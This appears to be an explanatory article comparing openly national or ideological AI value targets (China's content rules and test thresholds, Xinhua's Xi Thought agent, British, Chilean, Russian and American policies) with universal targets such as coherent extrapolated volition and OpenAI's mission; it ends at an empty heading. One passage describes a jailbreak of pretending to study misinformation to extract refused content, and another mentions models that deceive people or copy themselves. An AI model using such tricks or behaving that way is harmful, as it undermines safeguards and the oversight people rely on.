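# Openly national or ideological values for AI, compared with claims to serve all humanity

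## What does it mean to give an AI openly national or ideological values?

An alignment target is the set of values, interests or instructions that the makers of an artificial intelligence (AI) system want it to serve. Some governments and companies openly choose a particular target, meaning one that belongs to a single nation, ideology or faith. Gardels recounts in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment* that in 2023 China's internet regulator demanded that AI-generated content "should embody core socialist values". These are the party-state's twelve official values. Other developers announce a universal target, which they say serves all people or rests on values valid for all. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, describes its mission this way.

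Researchers use the word "alignment" for the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that this definition leaves open whose values are the proper target, so nobody can say whether a system is aligned without first saying for whom. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that appealing to "human values" does not settle this, because they vary between groups, conflict and change over time. He takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel a list of five things a developer might aim at: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. If a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter falsely telling his landlord that the roof leaks, a system that serves his instructions writes the letter. One that serves his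 interests warns him that he could lose his lease over the lie. One that serves values may refuse, depending on whose values they are, since some moral codes are more lenient about such a lie than others.

### How values enter a language model

A language model is a program that learns from text to produce more text, and its developers can put values into it at several stages. They first train it on an enormous body of writing, whose leanings carry over into the model. They then fine-tune it by training it further, first on example answers they want it to imitate and then on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media, summarizes evidence that even a small quantity of ideologically slanted example answers can shift a model's positions, with effects that spread from one topic to others. Some developers also write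 down principles and use them to generate the training feedback. Finally, developers can add filters, or "guardrails", which inspect what the user types and what the model returns, and block forbidden answers the model would otherwise give.

A state can own all of its AI infrastructure without giving its models national values. "Sovereign AI" is the usual name for AI that a state owns, controls or shapes, and people who use the term may be referring to chips, data, law or language. In *Sovereign remedies*, Ray (2025) divides the aims of such programs into four: compliance with local law, economic competitiveness, national security, and alignment with national or regional political and constitutional values. A country that runs an unmodified foreign model in data centres it has bought gains some independence, but does not pursue the fourth aim by doing so, because the model's values stay the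 same.

### Three universal targets

The most elaborate universal target, and one of the oldest, comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early work of AI safety theory. Yudkowsky asks what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, including strategy and politics, ought to do. He starts with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred would choose B if he knew the facts.

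Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same correction to all of humanity. The superintelligence would estimate what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further in one another's company. It would act where these corrected wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might block a minor, muddled wish of 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than steering everyone towards it. In the same essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building these rules into the starting procedure. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. If it worked, humanity's extrapolated wish could replace the whole procedure with something else.

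Yudkowsky's main reason for including everyone is that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also hoped to remove a motive for fighting over the AI's starting values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference entry, reserves the proposal for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets, and nobody is yet entitled to that confidence.

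In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only if it is meant to benefit everyone and to serve "widely shared ethical ideals". He saw it as a moral norm that researchers and firms could adopt voluntarily and that states might later write into law. The principle would still allow firms to profit. For example, a firm could promise to keep its earnings up to a trillion dollars a year and share anything above that with all of humanity. Bostrom conceded that the wording was vague and would eventually have to be turned into requirements that outsiders can verify.

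OpenAI's mission is the best-known universal target of a working laboratory. Its *About* page gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", the kind of duty a trustee has when managing someone else's property. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the versions in the company's tax filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI shortened the statement from several sentences to one, changed "humanity" to "all of humanity" and removed the mention of safety. Gioino (2026), in Fortune, connects the removal of the safety language with OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, though the company still writes,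 just below the mission, that it is building "safe and beneficial" AI. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI kept the phrase about all of humanity when it revised its principles in April 2026.

### Declared and undeclared targets

A target is declared if whoever sets it says publicly whose values it contains. Particular and universal targets can each be declared or undeclared, which gives four cases.

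| | Declared | Undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| Particular | China's government demands core socialist values from AI services | Chatbots give kinder answers about China's leaders in Chinese than in English, and no developer has announced such a slant |
| Universal | Yudkowsky proposes to follow the extrapolated wishes of all living people | A company has its chatbot refuse "harmful" requests in every country, and never says whose idea of harm it applies |

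The example of undeclared particular values comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which put the same questions to commercial models in both languages. Waight and colleagues also compared countries and found that models favour governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom. That comparison shows only a correlation, but from it and five other studies they conclude that state control of the media influences models through their training data. Developers may not have chosen this slant. Chinese text gathered from the web includes state media, so a developer who trains on it may produce the slant without intending to.

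Developers can give a model values without much intending to, through their choice of training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on one of two popular collections of example answers. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion, and scored each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Training on WildChat, which consists of real conversations between people and chatbots, raised a Llama model's probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 0.38. Training on Alpaca, which consists of machine-written exercises, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of an answer in favour of immigration by 0.15. WildChat probably had this effect because its chatbot replies came from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that tended to be noncommittal, and another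 company's model learned to answer the same way. Later training on preferred and rejected answers rarely undid these effects, because both answers in the standard collections express nearly the same values. The models had only three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the shifts may not be the same size in the largest systems.

According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), writers on alignment often leave "values" undefined and describe them in universal terms that obscure which values they mean.

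OpenAI's mission does not fit neatly into the table. The company has declared that all of humanity should benefit, but the mission does not specify whose values its systems should apply in deciding what counts as a benefit. Placing it properly requires separating the different meanings of "whose AI".

### Beneficiaries, value source and controller

LaCroix borrows the term "principal" from economics, where it means a person who delegates a task to an agent. He counts among an AI system's principals the companies and users it acts for and also the people it merely affects, and he observes that a system can perform almost perfectly for one group at the expense of the others. It also helps to distinguish three roles: the beneficiaries, whose interests count; the value source, who supplies the values; and the controller, who may change the target later. A target can be partial in any of these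 roles and impartial in the rest.

OpenAI names humanity as the beneficiary of its AI, but its mission does not specify where the AI's values should come from. An early statement hinted at a source, and Gardels quotes its belief that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills", which he interprets as Western individualism. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business. Bostrom's principle covers beneficiaries and values but not control.

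Yudkowsky addresses all three roles. His programmers may stop the system before its final launch but may never direct it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that drawing values from everyone does not guarantee that everyone benefits. If 80% of extrapolated humanity wished to disenfranchise the other 20%, the procedure might allow it. Yudkowsky declined to add a bill of rights to prevent this because, he argued, programmers who fix the outcome in advance have taken over the world themselves. Bostrom noticed that someone must also decide whether "everyone" includes future people, animals or digital minds when the system consults people's wishes.

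Suppose a government builds an assistant and offers it free to the whole world. Its officials draw the assistant's values from the national constitution and the country's main moral tradition. The assistant works equally hard for every user, and only the government may retrain it.

Suppose two nurses, one a citizen and one a foreigner, ask an AI with openly national values to check a table of drug doses. Both get the same careful help, so the AI is not partial among its users, though this doesn't settle how it treats people who never use it. Then both ask whether a daughter should give up a job overseas to look after her ailing father. They get the same answer, which follows the nation's view of family duty. Treating the nurses equally does not correct for the fact that the foreign nurse may not share that view.

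Neither conversation shows the partiality in control. Next year the government may decide that the assistant should tell foreigners its position on a border dispute, or that it should not help them at all. The foreigner cannot vote against this, though the citizen perhaps can. If an international body held control, outsiders could bargain over the values. If the government kept control but drew the values from a worldwide survey, the foreign nurse would hear more familiar advice, but only for as long as the government allowed it. Control is in this respect the most important of the three roles, since whoever holds it can later change the other two. It is also easy to leave out of a declaration. The government could truthfully advertise that its assistant helps everybody, and even publish the values, without mentioning who may rewrite them.

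### Honesty and danger

A developer who says openly whose values an AI carries may be more honest than one who claims to serve everybody. Gardels argues that no single conception of the good life suits all peoples. If he is right, an AI that is said to serve everybody will usually reflect some particular group's values. Ray reports such a complaint from Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research program, who finds "a very particular West Coast American bias" in Western models. On this view, a developer who names the values at least tells users what they are getting.

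The other question is whether a declared partial target would be more dangerous in a superintelligence. Today, the foreign nurse can switch to a competitor's assistant. If one system outmatched every rival, she would have no alternative, and its controllers might be able to make their values permanent. This is called lock-in, where one set of values stays dominant and can no longer change. Bostrom feared it even for well-meant values, because every past generation has held moral beliefs that its descendants found appalling.

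An AI can be dangerous even if its developer is honest about its target. The developer's statement is honest if it matches the target, while the danger depends on what the target is, who controls the system and how powerful it is. If a government truthfully announces that its superintelligence will disregard foreigners, foreigners have every reason to be afraid. A company that promises to serve humanity and releases a chatbot that follows Californian social norms has overstated its case, but may do little harm. What developers declare can still affect the danger, because people act on it. Outsiders who learn that an AI's target favors a particular group or ideology can refuse to use the product, bargain for a share in its control, or hurry to build a rival.

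## What do China's rules on core socialist values require of an AI?

China's government has written the values it wants AI to follow into its rules, which also set the percentage of a chatbot's answers that must pass a test. The Communist Party set out these twelve values at its 2012 congress and sorts them into three levels. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the nation. Freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law describe the society the Party wants. Patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness are virtues for the individual citizen.

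Many people who reject one-party rule could accept most of this list, since it includes democracy, freedom and equality. But a reader can learn fairly little from the twelve words alone about how a Chinese chatbot has to behave, because the party-state decides what they mean and its AI rules narrow them. A company must uphold democracy but also keep its chatbot from inciting anyone to overthrow the socialist system, so the chatbot has little room to argue that voters should be able to remove the party.

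### Article 4 of the Interim Measures

The values became binding on chatbots through the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires everyone who provides or uses such a service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The original Chinese text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), also lists content that services "must not generate", words the English translation leaves out. The ban covers content that incites people to subvert state power, overthrow the socialist system or split the country, and content that endangers national security and interests, harms the country's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and "fake and harmful information".

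Apart from a short phrase about upholding core socialist values, this clause lists things to avoid. Providers get no instructions for promoting values such as integrity or dedication. Article 5 encourages them to generate "positive, healthy, and uplifting" content but attaches no test or penalty.

The rules base an AI's values on a particular ideology and leave control with the state. They do not require an AI to help Chinese users more than foreign ones, and Article 4 requires providers to prevent discrimination by nationality, ethnicity, faith, sex, age and several other traits when they design algorithms and choose training data. The ban on endangering national interests comes closer to favoritism, because it protects China's interests and no clause protects any other country's.

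The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover laboratories that only do research or companies that offer their models only abroad. If a foreign service reaches the mainland public and breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to make corrections.

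### Thirty-one risks

Article 4 gives engineers little practical guidance. The numerical requirements come from national standard GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. Its drafting organizations include a research institute of the police ministry, several universities, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so some of the companies subject to the tests helped design them.

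An appendix to the standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. Eight of them count as violations of core socialist values:

- inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests or harming the national image
- inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
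- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- any other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit

These repeat the prohibitions of Article 4 almost word for word, with a catch-all at the end. They match the twelve values poorly. A chatbot that coached a user in deceiving a close friend would violate integrity and friendliness as ordinarily understood, but its answer would belong in this group only if it fitted one of the eight prohibitions. Most of the protection for equality comes from a separate group of nine risks, which covers discrimination.

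### From training data to finished service

A developer who follows the standard samples each source of training data, such as a web domain, data supplier or open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it shows any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the developer must leave out the entire source. After collection, the developer samples the data again and applies the same limit.

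Suppose a foreign newspaper's website holds 10,000 articles, and reviewers judge that 600 of them harm China's image or undermine national unity. Because that is 6 percent of the site, the developer can't use the other 9,400 articles either, including football reports and recipes. If reviewers judged only 400 harmful, the developer could filter those out and use the rest. Developers may use data from abroad, a category that includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.

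The remaining data is filtered using keyword lists, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human spot checks. Assessors then examine at least 4,000 items of each kind of data by hand, and 96 percent of them must be acceptable. They also run automatic checks on at least a tenth of all the data, and 98 percent of that sample must pass.

Human annotators then label example answers for fine-tuning. A second person must approve each label that teaches the model what to avoid, while ordinary labels need only spot checks by batch. During training, developers must treat the safety of answers as one of their main measures of quality.

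Once the service is running, the provider has to screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. It must also employ monitors, whose duties include keeping up with national policy. Even a model that runs on a user's own phone needs a keyword filter and a safety log. The requirements therefore cover every stage at which values can enter a language model, from the training text to the filters around the finished product.

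### The question banks

Before release, the developer needs a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly, and three banks of test questions, updated monthly. One bank has at least 2,000 questions for testing whether the model's answers are acceptable, another has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 it should answer. The standard also sets minimums for each type of risk, which can be used to calculate how much of the required effort goes to each group of risks.

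| Group of risks | Types | Test questions | Questions to refuse | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 400 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 180 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | none | none |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | none | none |
| Answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive services | 2 | 40 | none | none |
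| Sum of these minimums | 31 | 1,130 | 340 | 2,500 |
| Required size of the whole | | 2,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

The eight political and public-order risks make up about a quarter of the risk types but account for 35 percent of the 1,130 questions. Each type of discrimination gets as many questions as each of these eight risks, but half as many keywords. Developers may distribute the remaining 870 questions as they like.

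The rules require a model to answer some questions as well as refuse others. The questions it must answer have to include at least 20 each on China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, and at least 20 each on gender, age, occupation and health. A general chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail. It has to give some answer about the political system, and the content test limits what that answer may contain. A specialized model may skip topics outside its field, but it must then refuse questions about them.

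### What a 90 percent pass mark permits

For the content test, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 for automatic judging. In each sample, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. For the refusal tests, they draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5 percent of those it should answer.

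A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass. The State Administration for Market Regulation set one pass mark for all risks together and none for each type, so the failures may all be of one type. If a bank of exactly 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave a forbidden answer to every one would lose only about 2.5 percentage points. It could fail completely on four political risks in this way and still reach 90 percent if it made no other mistakes.

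The refusal test is stricter. If 20 of the 500 questions to refuse concern separatism, a sample of 300 will include about 12, and a model that answered them all could make only three more errors and still pass. Failing every question on two such subjects would mean about 24 errors, well over the limit. A model could therefore be wholly unreliable on one forbidden subject and pass both tests, but it probably couldn't pass if it were that unreliable on two.

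Users would see fewer violations than these figures suggest, because the 90 percent mark applies to the model's output before filtering, and the test questions focus on the risks more than ordinary conversation does. A passing score is also weak evidence about a model's values. The content test checks for the absence of 31 faults, and answers that support equality or the rule of law don't raise the score. Researchers have to measure separately how far Chinese models express the declared values.

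### How testing worked in 2024

Accounts of testing in practice predate the final standard. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes how developers dealt with a draft from May 2024 that already contained the 31 risks and the question banks. Developers could hire an outside agency to run the tests, but according to people in the industry almost all ran them themselves. They sent their annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions to the authorities with their licence application. Officials then got access to the model before its release and ran their own tests, which may have differed from those in the draft.

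The draft was only a "recommended" standard, without legal force, and the T in the final standard's number marks it as recommended too. A developer who wanted a licence still had good reason to comply. Bit Wise cites NetEase, a Chinese technology company, as saying that provincial offices of the internet regulator often wanted higher scores than the draft required. NetEase advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of 97 percent instead of 95. NetEase sells compliance services, so it profits from customers' caution, but its advice makes it unlikely that officials treated the published numbers as a maximum.

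Enforcement of the rules on training data looked weaker. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing claimed that companies could train on forbidden data and hide it from the regulator, and Chinese lawyers said that the requirements to trace data and respect copyright were hard to enforce. In an April 2024 article, Alibaba asked regulators to relax their control of training data and restrict outputs more instead. Models could then be trained on much material that they were not allowed to output. The translators of the final standard, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also find it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely.

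The draft did not require testers to try to trick a model. Bit Wise describes a hypothetical user who asks about the Tiananmen Square protests, is refused, and then claims to be studying foreign misinformation and asks for examples. A model could pass the question-bank tests and still be tricked this way. Commercial Chinese chatbots resisted such simple tricks, partly because they usually ended the conversation after refusing.

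Bit Wise concludes that political content control was the regulators' main concern. The equal number of test questions for discrimination is some evidence against this. However, the draft of May 2024 supports the conclusion, because it dropped an instruction, included in a technical document of February 2024, for developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons. None of the 31 risks in the final standard covers such dangers directly.

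### New rules and data in 2026

Regulators have since extended the values to AI companions. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The rules came into force on 15 July and exempt customer service, work assistants and teaching tools. Several of their provisions deal with emotional dependence, suicide and the protection of children. For example, providers may not offer minors a virtual partner, and they must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use.

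The draft and final versions of China's interim measures on humanlike interactive AI services each mention core socialist values twice, but in different wording. Article 6 of the December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), encouraged companies to build a range of applications in keeping with the values. Article 10 told them to train on datasets that conform to the values and embody fine traditional Chinese culture. In the final version, available in Japanese translation as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), Article 11 still requires training data to conform to the values but no longer mentions traditional culture. The final version also drops the encouragement to build suitable applications, and Article 8 instead forbids services to generate content that goes against core socialist values.

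That ban may reach further than the national standard does. In the standard, a violation of the values consists of subversion, separatism and the other listed offences. Article 8 of the new rules lists violating the values alongside subversion and separatism, so it presumably means something additional, which the rules do not define. The same list includes "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can order a service to close, which matters far more to a large company than the fine they can also impose. That fine is up to 100,000 yuan (roughly 15,000 dollars), or twice that if users' lives or health suffer.

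On 30 April 2026 the regulator also began a four-month enforcement campaign. According to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), the campaign's targets included disinformation, harm to minors, distortions of classic literature and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values. Officials were also to check whether large models were properly registered, how developers reviewed safety, and whether training datasets were secure. This gave the regulator a chance to inspect training data, where developers had found it easiest to cut corners.

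The state also helps supply training data. ITHome's *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026) reports that on 15 September the Cyber Security Association of China released the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0, a 120-gigabyte collection available to developers who register. The association compiled it with the national emergency response centre for computer networks and companies such as Baidu, iFlytek and Zhihu, under the guidance of the central cyberspace office. The announcement describes the data as high-quality and trusted and does not mention core socialist values, so it does not prove that the data was selected on ideological grounds. Developers train large models on many terabytes of data, so this corpus could supply only a small part.

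### An agent for Xi Jinping Thought

Commercial chatbots mostly have to avoid violating core socialist values, but the state news agency Xinhua has built an AI to promote the party's ideology. Reuters' *China turns to AI to spread Xi Jinping ideology* (2026) describes stock exchange filings in which Xinhua's subsidiary Xinhuanet planned to invest over 1.1 billion yuan in "Xinhua Yudian", an agent for studying and spreading the thought of President Xi Jinping. The agent would draw on Xinhua's own "pure and clean" archive, and officials could use it to check that their documents quoted Xi correctly.

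Xinhua's AI agent had predecessors. The party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo, topped Apple's Chinese app store for a while after its launch in 2019. In May 2024, the internet regulator presented a chatbot trained on Xi's writings, according to The Insider's *Агенство «Синьхуа» вложит больше 1 млрд юаней в ИИ-агента*.

Besides declaring the source of its values, the project is unusually open about who controls its AI agents. 張 (2026) reports in *推廣習思想 中國研發AI工具*, for Taiwan's Liberty Times, that it follows the principle that AI agents belong to the party and that the party controls them. The intended users are staff of party and government bodies, universities, research institutes and state enterprises.

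The English description was vaguer. On 26 June, Xinhua (2026) announced the launch of a "newsbot" with a focus on "political theories, mainstream values, advanced culture, and authoritative information", without mentioning Xi. Chinese officials often speak of AI in universal terms abroad, and someone who followed only the English news might not realize how specific to China this product is.

### What counts as a violation

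The principle and the 31 risks are public, but the details of what counts as a violation mostly are not. Under the standard, each provider writes its own test questions and criteria for recognizing each risk. Providers must tell users about the limits of the service, the models behind it and the rules for suspending accounts, but the standard does not require them to publish their keywords, questions or criteria.

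Suppose two companies have to decide whether an answer about the death toll of a mining disaster harms the national image. One treats official figures as safe and outside estimates as harmful, and the other allows both. Each tests its model against its own criteria and reports a score of 96 percent. A user who asks both chatbots about the disaster still gets different answers, and cannot tell from the published rules which company interpreted them correctly.

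Officials can narrow such differences by running their own tests before release. A company that does not know what officials will ask has a reason to make its chatbot refuse more than the law requires, though the 5 percent limit on needless refusals discourages this. When a chatbot does refuse, the user cannot tell whether a law forbade the answer, an official objected to it, or the company was just being careful.

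## Which other governments and developers declare particular values for their AI?

Sovereign AI programs have at least three aims. Some want domestic companies to own the data centres or models, so that no foreign supplier can withdraw them. Some want models that cover the languages, history and customs of people whom foreign developers have neglected. Others promote stated values, as China does with its core socialist values. A program can have all three aims, but only the third involves declaring particular values for an AI.

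### Britain's fund for AI companies

The British government started a fund called Sovereign AI on 16 April 2026. At the launch, the technology secretary told company founders that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker" (Kendall, 2026, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). She wanted the country to have more control over the technology and to gain more from it, "for all of our people". *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026), a market report on the American government's trade site, says the program is worth £500 million and includes grants of up to $12 million for AI datasets and automated laboratories.

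The fund buys shares in startups and gives them free computing time on the country's largest supercomputers. It also gets them visa decisions within one working day and pays the legal fees of those that want to become British companies. One of its first two investments went to Callosum, which builds AI infrastructure.

Kendall listed the rule of law and an "unwavering belief in Parliamentary democracy" among Britain's strengths, along with its universities and venture capital. She offered these as reasons to found a company in Britain and did not ask anyone to train these political values into a model. No condition she announced would stop a company that took a grant from building a chatbot hostile to Parliament. She also promised that the fund's investment committee would choose companies without political interference, which would make it harder for ministers to use the money to spread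 their own values.

### Latam-GPT

Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence led the development of Latam-GPT, a language model for Latin America and the Caribbean, and presented it on 10 February 2026. Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), an article on the country's promotional website, says the project started from a "lack of cultural and linguistic representation" in existing systems. At the launch, President Gabriel Boric illustrated the problem by comparing how much information is available about European and Latin American historical events, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty*. Buenos Aires Times' *Latam-GPT* (2026) reports that the developers also hoped to counter "prejudices" about the region.

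Latam-GPT's training text includes indigenous languages as well as Spanish and Portuguese. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* mentions Quechua, Guaraní and Mapudungun, whose grammar makes them hard for a model to learn even when it has the vocabulary.

Representing a culture is different from promoting its values. If a student in Santiago asks about a battle in Chile's war of independence, a model trained on more Chilean history will probably give her a better answer, and that doesn't require changing anyone's values. If she then asks whether abortion should be legal, the model could describe how opinion differs between Chile and its neighbours. The developers' announced aims do not specify which side it should take.

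Latam-GPT may still have picked up leanings from its training text, some of which came from outside Latin America. Convergencia Latina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026) explains that the developers started from Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model made by the American company Meta. The Chilean team's extra data may have only partly changed whatever values Llama had from Meta's training.

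### Russia's "sovereign" and "national" models

In drafting its AI law, Russia has made strict demands for national AI without, so far, specifying its values. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) describes two kinds of model in the June version of the bill. A Russian legal entity must create a "sovereign" model entirely by itself and run it on infrastructure in Russia. A "national" model may contain open-source components, but the key development must be Russian. Only these models could receive state support or operate in critical infrastructure. A Russian model built on Llama, as Latam-GPT is, could not be "sovereign" and might struggle to qualify as "national".

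These definitions depend on who made a model and where it runs, so a model with any view of religion, the family or the state could meet them. The lower house of parliament passed the law on 8 July 2026. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the law as a framework that mainly offers developers incentives. The law has only 13 articles, and in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026), Thotahewage and Tarasenko expected the first detailed regulations in autumn. The government could still use those regulations to add requirements about values.

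Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* argues that Russia is turning AI into a weapon of propaganda. It treats the models' attention to Russian and the other languages of the post-Soviet states as an attempt to keep influence over Russia's neighbours. The center has an interest in this reading because Ukraine is at war with Russia, but its point about language is fair. A Kazakh speaker might welcome a model that understands Kazakh well, but the model would also give its Russian owners a way to reach her. Chile's work on Guaraní for Latam-GPT is less worrying in this respect because anyone can take the model and alter it.

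Judging by their sponsors' announcements, the British, Latin American and Russian programs therefore all seek control or representation. These cases are too few to establish what most sovereign AI programs seek, but they show that the word "sovereign" is poor evidence that a program aims to give its AI particular values. The word is better evidence about the future, because a state that controls its models can choose their values later.

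### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States is the hardest country to classify. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
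- Ideological neutrality: models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and may not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Part of the order's definition of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) covers plain inaccuracy, such as distorting facts about race or sex. Trump's first example is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. People of any politics could call that an error. But the definition also covers the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism, and whether these exist and how much they explain are partly factual questions.

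Suppose a housing official asks a model why black and white applicants with similar incomes get mortgages at different rates. Social scientists disagree about whether systemic racism is part of the explanation. Truth-seeking requires the model to set out the evidence on both sides, but the definition of DEI gives vendors a reason to leave one side out.

The order applies only to what the government buys. Trump wrote that Washington "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A company that ignores the order's two principles loses federal customers but can still sell to everyone else, whereas China bars companies that ignore its rules from serving the mainland public. The order could still affect ordinary users if developers find it cheaper to train one model for all their customers.

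### What American agencies require now

The order remained in force in late October 2026, but agencies have written it into contracts in different ways. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, instructed them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025). The document's version of the neutrality principle leaves out "such as DEI", so it names no ideology. Vendors must supply at least a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its risks, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

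For some uses, an agency may also request the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), the kinds of output that filters block, any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, and the results of bias tests that use pairs of political questions. A tester might ask a model to write a speech praising a Democratic senator and another praising a Republican, then compare them. Such pairs can reveal a slant in either direction, which makes them a better test of neutrality than a list of forbidden concepts. But vendors run the tests themselves, and Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes OMB for allowing this and for examining existing contracts too weakly. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless OMB extends them.

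The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has since softened the wording of its AI contract clause. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the March 2026 draft banned AI components made or controlled by foreigners, but GSA dropped the ban in June after industry complained. The final version also removes the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective.

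GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Officials will have to decide what counts as ideological. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the changes but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

The clause took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must use American-made systems as far as possible and disclose any changes made at a foreign government's request. These provisions favor American control of AI systems but do not prescribe the systems' values.

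The Pentagon issued stricter guidance one day later. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October in which John Tenaglia, a senior contracting official, gave buyers standard language for enforcing both principles. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* quotes him as writing, "Compliance with the E.O. and OMB Memorandum is mandatory." A contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that an AI answer may have broken the rules. OMB's instructions also bind civilian agencies, so the neutrality principle still applies to them despite GSA's milder clause.

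### "American values" in the Action Plan

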